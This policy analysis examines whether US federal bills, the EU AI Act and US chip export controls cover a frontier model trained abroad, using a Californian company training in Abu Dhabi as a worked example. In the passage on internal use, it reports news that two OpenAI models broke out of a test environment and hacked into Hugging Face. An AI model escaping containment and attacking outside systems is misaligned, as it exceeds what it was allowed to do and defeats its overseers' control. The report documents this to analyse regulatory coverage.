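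Several duties would cover a foreign site better than the state laws do. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including the security of weights, so a company couldn't lower its own standard below them before moving. A developer would also have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours, including a theft in Abu Dhabi that harmed no one, which the state laws don't cover. But the annual registration wouldn't reveal the Emirati site because, like the state registrations, it doesn't list data centres.

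The bill is less clear about the training period. It covers a model only if someone makes it available or uses it in interstate or foreign commerce, and its training used more than 10^26 operations. The example run would pass that threshold after about 30 of its 90 days, but the company's staff don't start using the model until April. From then on, staff in San Francisco who send requests to servers in Abu Dhabi are probably using it in foreign commerce, so the company would have to send the government a summary of the risks every three months.

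The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring ten years in prison.

It is uncertain whether such an order could stop training in the Emirates. The bill doesn't name US persons or mention training abroad, and after *Morrison* the words "foreign commerce" are not enough to make it apply there. The government would have to argue that managers in San Francisco were directing the development. If a court agreed, enforcement would be fairly simple, because a court can order a company under its jurisdiction to stop doing something abroad, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Steele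 v. Bulova Watch* (1952). The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer to continue, but an Emirati data-centre operator with no American business could probably ignore it.

Read literally, the definition of an affiliate omits any subsidiary that the developer owns directly, including a foreign one, because it covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary." This looks like a drafting mistake. Emergency orders would probably still reach such a subsidiary as a party helping the developer, but a court might not count its revenue and spending toward the size tests.

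The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois would probably survive because they fall outside those areas. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue to enforce the federal duties.

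The timing could leave a gap between state and federal duties. The bar on state laws has no starting date, so it would apply at once, while developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. If Congress passed the same text on 1 March 2027, the Californian company would no longer need a framework under California law, and federal law would not require one until March 2028, five months after the company released its model. Its first federal summary of internal risks might not be due until the reporting system opened, which could be as late as the end of August. Under California law, summaries would have been due from April. A company training in Texas would face the same gap, so this is no reason to go abroad.

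### Plans that focus on release

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft Senate bill that would instead impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in court. How much power the government would have was still under discussion.

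A power to block releases applies equally to models from Abu Dhabi and Texas, and it raises few extraterritoriality problems if the release is in the United States. But on its own it would not cover the six months of internal use. The duty of care might, depending on whether the final text treats an unreleased model as a product.

Some older bills had similar triggers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, covered models "accessible to users in the United States". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal to ban the deployment of advanced models unless their developers complied with a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would instead let the Commerce Secretary designate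 which developers must report incidents, and the secretary could presumably consider foreign training when choosing them.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, so a Californian company could have both federal and state duties. The sponsors were still collecting advice on the bill's text, and how far it applies abroad will depend on how they define a developer.

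### Voluntary testing by the government

The federal government already tests frontier models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025, continued to test both companies' systems that year. Roll Call reported that President Trump signed an executive order at the start of June 2026 setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies.

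Where a model is trained makes little difference to this kind of testing. Evaluators need access to the model, which a developer can provide from its headquarters, but not to the chips that trained it. The Californian company could hand over its model for testing between April and October 2027 just as it would after a training run in Texas. It could also decline testing without moving anything abroad.

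Many groups want binding rules because of that weakness. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations called the companies' recent transparency commitments "ultimately only voluntary" and asked for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

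The government may already have more influence over releases than a voluntary arrangement would give it. In its August blueprint for federal legislation, ARI (2026) claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, a company that trained a model in the Emirates would face the same pressure when it wanted to sell it in the US. The FRONTIER Act would limit this informal pressure by requiring officials, including the president, to use the bill's emergency procedure to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

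## Do EU rules cover a model trained outside the EU?

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers a model trained anywhere in the world once its developer makes it available in the EU. Article 2, which ETO Agora reproduces, applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, including a provider in "a third country". The Californian company in the worked example therefore has the same EU duties whether it trains in Texas or Abu Dhabi, and could avoid them only by keeping the model out of the EU.

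The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that sells a model under its own name as the provider, even if another company developed it on the seller's behalf. Hiring an Emirati contractor to train the model would not shift the duties to the contractor. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

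### The duties in Articles 51 to 55

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market there. There is a separate dispute over whether EU copyright law applies to training done outside the EU.

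Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The example model used 30 times the EU threshold. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, for instance because it is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, so a frontier developer has few grounds for claiming an exception.

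The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main run starts, and the notice can be due before training begins. If the Californian company settled its plans on 1 December 2026 for a run in January, it would have to notify by 15 December. Waiting for the actual count would gain the company little, because the run performs about 3.3 × 10^24 operations a day and would pass 10^25 in about three days, with the notice due two weeks later.

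The notice must include the compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. The Commission doesn't list the location of the chips among the required contents, but it would at least know that a large training run was coming, months before California received its first summary of risks from internal use.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The security duty extends to the data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Commission also counts serious security breaches as reportable incidents, including thefts of model weights that harm nobody. The state laws don't require reports of such thefts.

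It is less clear when these duties begin. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle starts with the main training run, and risk management has to cover all of it. But Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the company could argue that it has no duties until October 2027. That is risky for a company that plans to sell in Europe, because once the model is on sale, the Commission can ask how the company managed the risks from January onwards. The argument is much more useful to a company that never brings the model to Europe.

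The EU counts the compute used to train each model, regardless of who did the training. Splitting the run among four subsidiaries might work under California's definition, but it would not lower the EU total, because that total includes the compute used to train any existing weights the model starts from.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission's examples include a download, a cloud service, a phone app, a website chatbot and an API.

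A developer can place a model on the EU market without dealing with any European customers. Suppose the Californian company sells access to an American start-up, which builds the model into an app and sells the app in Germany. The Commission would treat the model as placed on the EU market and the Californian company as its provider. The company can prevent this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including for products that others build on the model. If the start-up then sells the app in Germany anyway, it becomes the model's provider, and it would struggle to document a training run it had no part in.

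Article 2 also covers AI systems outside the EU if someone uses their output inside it. This partly addresses the scenario from Yew and colleagues. But the clause applies to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or a hiring tool, and doesn't mention general-purpose models, so it would not by itself trigger the duties in Articles 51 to 55.

Distillation may leave the same gap as in New York, if the company sells Europeans only a small model trained to imitate the large one. The Commission doesn't add the large model's training compute to the small one's total, although it does count the compute spent generating unpublished training data. The small model could well stay below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, but it has to decide this for the particular model, and the company would have no systemic-risk duties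 for that model until it does.

### The dispute over models kept for internal use

From April to October 2027, only the company's own staff use the example model. OpenAI similarly had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. It is unsettled whether the Act applies during such a period.

The case against coverage relies on the wording of Article 2. The Act applies to AI *systems* that a company places on the market or "puts into service", but to general-purpose *models* only when a company places them on the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, says the duties for models begin then. It also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

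The case for coverage relies on a different sentence in the same recital. If a company builds its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". Developers rarely give their staff a bare model, because a model is more useful as part of a system such as a coding agent. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the ordinary meaning of "market". Andrš also warns companies not to assume that the rules don't cover a model they keep in-house (*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, 2026).

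The Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. A large model that stays in-house but produces the training data for a small model sold in Europe might qualify. That reading would close much of the distillation gap.

Companies might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo compares this exemption with EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from research aimed at a product. On that reading, a model built to study how deception arises in AI could be exempt, but one that helps develop the company's next commercial model could not.

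Most of these arguments depend mainly on where people use the model. If only staff in San Francisco use it, the Commission would have to show that it was essential to something the company already sold in Europe. If engineers in a Dublin office use it too, the case for coverage is fairly strong. The location of the training run makes no difference in either situation.

In July 2026, The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. According to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches.

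Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission's idea of a lifecycle suggests which incidents the duty could cover. A developer's later tests of a model it already sells in the EU belong to the same lifecycle, but if it has never offered the model there, the Commission must first win the argument about internal use.

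### A model trained in the EU and sold elsewhere

The Act also has a gap for models trained in the EU but sold only elsewhere. If the Californian company trained its model in France and sold it only in the United States, it would not place the model on the Union market, and Article 2(8) would exempt the development work. Articles 51 to 55 would probably not apply, so a French official could know where the model was trained and still have no power under the Act to ask about its risks.

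The company would have to be careful about who used the finished model, because if its staff in France used it in a coding agent, that would arguably be "own use in the Union". Other EU laws that depend on location, such as those on data protection, could also apply to the site. Norway is a separate case because it is outside the EU but adopts much of the EU's market law by agreement.

Training in Europe rather than the Gulf therefore doesn't by itself change whether the AI Act's model duties apply to a developer, so the Act gives developers little reason to avoid European sites.

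### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluations can take place before release.

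Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is more than the cost of the example training run and far above the state fines.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission didn't name the recipients, and that it didn't write to some providers because it was already in close contact with them. By late November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected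 the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission was still gathering information, so nobody yet knows how it will use its stronger powers.

The AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). An open letter that Uuk summarises contains a request that the EU build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute. The Act lets officials examine a model through a programming interface or its source code, but it gives them no right to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Texas.

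The AI Office has opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, which could help it learn of problems at foreign sites. For example, a technician employed by the Emirati data-centre operator could use it to report a break-in. The Californian and Illinois whistleblower rules don't protect that technician, and it is unclear whether any other law would protect the technician's job.

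The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the Act, changed little for these models. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which already applied, or the Commission's power to enforce them.

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document with detailed safety and security measures. By August 2025, signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Companies that refuse keep all their duties under the Act, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests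 for information and for access to their models.

### Do companies follow EU rules everywhere?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to the AI Act while it was still a proposal. They argue, in part, that companies will follow EU rules worldwide if making one product is cheaper than making two.

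The cost of making two versions depends on the stage at which they diverge. Switching off a feature for European users costs little, but training a separate European model would cost the Californian company roughly another $400 million. It is also hard to secure a model for European customers alone, because a thief would get the same weights whichever customers the company meant to protect. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for rules about training and security than for rules about product features.

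There is some evidence that companies are changing what they do to comply with the Act. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that OpenAI is publishing summaries of its training data and that Anthropic will add a watermark to text from future Claude models. People everywhere can read a published summary, so that duty automatically has a worldwide effect. A watermark is a better test of the Act's effect outside Europe, because a company could in principle apply it only in Europe.

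Companies have also delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU:

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Main legal issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Llama 3.2 vision models (Meta) | September 2024 | No licence for EU-based companies | Data protection |
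| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | Competition rules for large platforms |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None specified |

These cases show that companies are willing to keep a product out of Europe, at least for a while. They are weak evidence about the AI Act, because all of them began before its duties for general-purpose models applied, and the known disputes were mostly about other laws. Most of the delays ended within six months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe on 7 August 2025, the same day as elsewhere and five days after the new duties took effect. This is only one example, but GPT-5 is the kind of product the Act was written for.

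Meta's Llama licence comes closest to an exit from the EU market. It denied individuals and companies based in the EU the rights to the vision models, but let Europeans use products that others had built on them. An American company could therefore build a vision model into an app and sell it in Germany. Under the Commission's guidelines, Meta would probably still count as the model's provider, and so fall under the EU rules, because it had not clearly excluded the EU.

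### What the Californian company could do

The company plans to start selling in the EU in October 2027. It therefore has to notify the Commission around the time it plans the training run, manage risks and secure the Emirati site from January, and appoint a representative by October. Delaying the European launch until 2028 would postpone some paperwork, but the Commission could still ask about everything since training began.

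To avoid the model duties altogether, the company would have to withhold the model from Europe permanently, forbid its customers to build it into products for the EU, and keep its European staff from using it. It would lose its European revenue from the model and still have to comply with California's law. It could do this with a model trained in Texas, so training in Abu Dhabi instead would not help it avoid the duties.

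## Can US export licences be used to oversee data centres abroad?

Export licences already give Washington some control over data centres abroad. The known licence conditions cover who uses the chips and how well the site protects them, but none requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities. BIS could probably add some safety conditions to licences for the Emirates, where the Californian company in the worked example plans to train. If the company trained in Norway instead, the chips could be sent there without a licence, so BIS could not impose conditions this way.

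### How export law follows a chip

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which still apply to an item when it is abroad. They cover American-made chips anywhere in the world, and advanced chips that a foreign factory makes with certain American software or equipment. The second group matters a lot because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of Nvidia's chips, and some never enter the United States on their way to a customer. The "foreign direct product" rule covers these foreign-made chips, and BIS kept the rule's worldwide reach when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

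Sending a chip from Texas to Abu Dhabi is an export, and sending it on to Riyadh is a re-export. Changing the chip's user or use within the Emirates is a "transfer (in-country)", which can also need a licence, even if the chip stays where it is. G42 might therefore need permission to hand its chips to another Emirati company, even years after they arrived.

BIS can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, and breaking a condition violates export law. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. If the 96,000 H100s in the worked example cost $25,000 each, the maximum fine would be about $4.8 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's safety law. BIS can also cut a company off from further American exports, which a data-centre operator would probably fear more than a fine.

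Renting out computing power is a weak point in this system. According to the law firm Wiley's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing cloud computing is not subject to the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Chinese developers could therefore rent chips abroad that suppliers could not ship to them without a licence. A training run isn't an export either, so BIS can regulate it only through the chips it uses.

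### Which host countries need a licence

Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on lists of countries called Country Groups. BIS first aimed its controls at China, then broadened them in October 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the October package as closing loopholes. Advanced chips now need a licence for export to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are in D:4, a list drawn up over concerns about missile technology. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

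The November 2026 rule added five countries that are in none of these groups. The table shows how the rules apply to chips that an American company owns and to chips that a local operator buys and rents out.

| Host country | American company's own chips | Local operator's chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | No licence if the exporter files reports | Licence needed |
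| Norway, United Kingdom, Japan, India | No licence | No licence |

Chip exports to any country, including Norway, need a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent company or if the data centre will supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Neither condition applies to an American developer training its own model in Norway, so the supplier can ship 96,000 H100s there without asking BIS for a licence.

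The exclusion for American companies might not apply if the Californian company rented chips in Malaysia. It covers chips whose final recipient or end user is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there. A Malaysian operator would receive the chips, and the Californian company would use them only remotely. The company could argue that it is the end user, but in export rules that term normally means the person abroad who receives and uses the item, so a cautious supplier would apply for a licence.

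### Pre-approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS can also approve a trusted buyer in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence each time. It has run this "validated end-user" (VEU) programme since 2007 and extended it to data centres in the autumn of 2024. Applicants had to describe their security, identify their current and potential customers, and accept visits by US officials. This gave BIS a way to inspect foreign data centres, which none of the state safety laws provides.

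The Biden administration built a much larger system around this programme in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), it was meant to give countries and companies access if they were willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations".

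The rule measured chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP

As Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains, most countries outside the group of close allies could each receive a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027 under ordinary licences. That is about 50,000 H100s. The cluster in the worked example has 1.52 billion TPP, almost twice one country's allowance.

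A company could exceed this allowance by becoming a validated end user. American companies could apply for a "universal" version that covered sites in most of the world, with three limits:

- At least half of the company's AI computing power had to stay in the United States.
- No more than a quarter could be outside the United States and the listed allies.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside that group.

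The Californian company would have needed the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s worldwide to put 96,000 in the Emirates under the 7% limit. Probably only the largest cloud companies had anything close to that in early 2025. If the Californian company had rented from G42 instead, G42 would have needed a "national" version of the approval, which had a separate cap for each company and country.

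These limits would have restricted offshore training directly, although BIS designed them to keep computing power under friendly control. Officials would also have learned where large sites were, because a universal validated end user had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data centre. The state laws don't require developers to report sites.

Norway was on the list of close allies, so the Californian company could have shipped chips there under an exception. But the buyer had to certify that it would follow rules on re-exporting the chips and renting them out. For orders above 253 million TPP, the supplier also had to send the certificate to BIS before the first shipment. The example order is six times that size, so BIS would have known about it.

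### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule was also the first US export rule to control the weights of AI models. It covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those with published weights and those less powerful than the best published model. It would also have covered weights from a training run in Abu Dhabi, because it treated a model as a product of the American chips that trained it.

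This control came close to supervising the results of a training run abroad. BIS would normally have refused licences to send such weights to companies headquartered outside the listed allies, and a developer using the main exception would have had to store them in a data centre that met BIS's security standards. But the control concerned who could hold the weights, so a developer could have complied without ever testing its model. A developer could also have avoided the control by publishing the weights, which would have undermined any aim of stopping dangerous models from spreading.

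Almost none of this took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a year from publication to meet its main security requirements. After protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

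The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) report in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. They expected little practical effect, because the office can't make BIS enforce anything. BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the control on weights.

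The fate of the validated end-user programme for data centres is less clear. Gayed (2026) reports in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS removed the whole framework. At the least, the repeal ended the caps and the split between universal and national approvals, which were part of the Diffusion Rule.

### The licences for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

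Without the Diffusion Rule, the US government controlled chip exports to the Gulf through individual licences and negotiations between governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. A GB300 does roughly two and a half times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100, so each company's allowance was equivalent to nearly 90,000 H100s, slightly fewer than the cluster in the worked example.

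The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It didn't publish the terms, and the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licensing information confidential, so nobody outside the governments and companies involved can rule out a condition about the models themselves. But the announcement mentioned no such condition, and an administration that wanted credit for AI safety would presumably have mentioned one.

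American companies also need licences to ship chips to the Emirates. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had permission to send more chips to its data centres there, equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s or about 19,000 H100s. Its partnership with G42 also includes an assurance agreement that the two companies drew up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. When they announced it in 2024, they promised to follow laws on trade, security and "responsible AI". This promise is the closest thing to a safety commitment in the known Gulf arrangements, but it adds little where no law requires a safety test.

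### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) current chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting access abroad to chips they can't import. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo, such as China). BIS's definition of knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking who will use the chips.

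The duty also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Thailand receives chips for local customers and later starts renting many of them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers when BIS published the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they risk losing future shipments. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop.

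"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to both Morrison Foerster and Wiley's briefing. Morrison Foerster adds that operators must count linked data centres together, so splitting a Chinese customer's work between two connected buildings doesn't help. In H100s the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

At the speed assumed in the worked example, 758 chips would take more than ten years to train a model at the American frontier threshold:

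10^26 ÷ (758 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.5 years

They would do only about 7 × 10^24 operations even in nine months, which is about the longest run that makes economic sense. That is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the rule applies to far smaller clusters than a frontier run needs. BIS also wanted to restrict the computing that Chinese companies use to run models, so it had reasons to choose a low figure.

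The current threshold matters for safety rules because it shows what the Bureau of Industry and Security can ask suppliers to check. A cluster that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s, or 510 million in total processing performance (TPP). That is 42 times the current threshold, so a rule aimed only at frontier runs would cover far fewer sites than the current one does.

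The second part of the rule requires licences for the five added countries because BIS thinks they pose an unacceptable risk that chips will reach the wrong users. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

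American companies don't need a licence in those five countries if the exporter files reports. Gayed writes that these are due monthly and that the first cycle began on 1 December. The company that ships or transfers the chips must file them, and it may know nothing about what the developer trains on the chips. The reports could help BIS keep track of where large American clusters are, but they are a poor substitute for notice that a training run is about to start.

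### What the known conditions require

The table sorts the conditions by purpose. It includes a January 2026 rule that let suppliers apply to sell Nvidia's H200 chips in China, because the rule's published conditions are unusually detailed.

| Measure | Diversion and customers | Security of the site | Safety of the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data-centre VEU programme, 2024 | Customer information, official visits | Security plans | None known |
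| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Caps, certificates, limits on renting out chips | Standards for data centres and weights | None known |
| Gulf licences, 2025 | Reports to the government | Unpublished requirements | None known |
| H200 rule for China, 2026 | Customer checks, list of certain remote users, limit on sales | Physical security measures | None known |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Licence for serving Chinese companies, customer checks | Depends on the licence | None known |

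The security conditions have some value for safety. A stolen frontier model is dangerous partly because the thief can remove its safeguards, and a guarded building with tight access controls makes theft harder. But no condition in the table would help if the developer misjudged what its model can do or used it internally without adequate monitoring.

The H200 rule is the closest in form to a safety requirement. Before export, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale has to test samples of the chips. This is a reasonable template for independent testing of models, but the laboratory checks only that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The rule also requires the buyer to control who can train models on the chips, but it doesn't cover what the models can do.

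### Does BIS have the power to add safety conditions?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) broad authority. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists its powers under the act, which include requiring licences and taking other action necessary to carry out the act, unless another law forbids it. The act's stated purposes include keeping items away from programmes to build weapons of mass destruction and from activities meant to disrupt critical infrastructure.

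BIS already justifies its chip controls by what AI models could do, warning in the November rule that models trained on American chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks. BIS could argue that if these risks justify controlling who trains a model, they also justify asking whether an approved user's model can do these things. A licence condition might require the Californian company to test whether its model can help with biological weapons before using it internally, and to send BIS the result.

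A developer would reply that export law is about keeping dangerous items from adversaries. The act directs the government to restrict exports only to the extent necessary for national security or foreign policy, and an American company training its own model at a guarded site in Abu Dhabi hasn't diverted anything. On this view, BIS would be using a chip licence to write a general safety law that Congress has declined to pass. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for policies of great economic and political importance.

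The 2023 reporting duty gives this objection some support, because President Biden based it on the Defense Production Act rather than export law. He did so partly out of necessity, because most training runs took place in the United States and involved no export. His choice shows only that export law can't cover domestic training. It doesn't settle what BIS may demand when a company needs a licence.

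A lawsuit would also be hard to win. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule, which let the agency put the November rule into force at once (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Act also rules out the usual lawsuits against agency decisions, leaving mainly claims that BIS broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. A company that sues over one licence condition still has to ask the same officials for its next licence.

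Some safety conditions are much easier to defend than others. BIS could almost certainly require an operator to report any break-in or theft of weights, because that is close to the diversion it already polices. This would cover many thefts that the state laws leave out. Tests for weapons and cyberattack capabilities also fit the act's purposes fairly well. A condition about a model that deceives its developers would be harder to justify, unless BIS could connect the deception to weapons or cyberattacks.

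### Would safety conditions work in practice?

BIS is small for the job of overseeing data centres abroad. Its budget for the 2024 fiscal year was about $190 million, which had to cover everything from machine tools to missile parts. In 2023, researchers noted that it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Few of its officials are likely to know how to judge a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities, so BIS might file a long risk assessment without evaluating it.

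But very few sites can carry out a frontier training run, so there would be few assessments. BIS expected its H200 rule to bring only about 100 extra licence applications a year, and the number of frontier runs abroad would presumably be far lower. BIS could also pass the assessments to CAISI, which belongs to the same department and already tests frontier models. Checking what happens at a site would be harder. BIS normally needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a site abroad, and an inspector wouldn't learn much about the model from visiting a server hall.

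BIS has the most influence before the chips arrive. Suppose it decided in December 2026 that it wanted a risk assessment for the training run planned for January. If G42 had already received the chips under a licence without that condition, BIS would have to change the licence's terms. Its regulations let it revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, but it couldn't easily get 96,000 chips back from Abu Dhabi.

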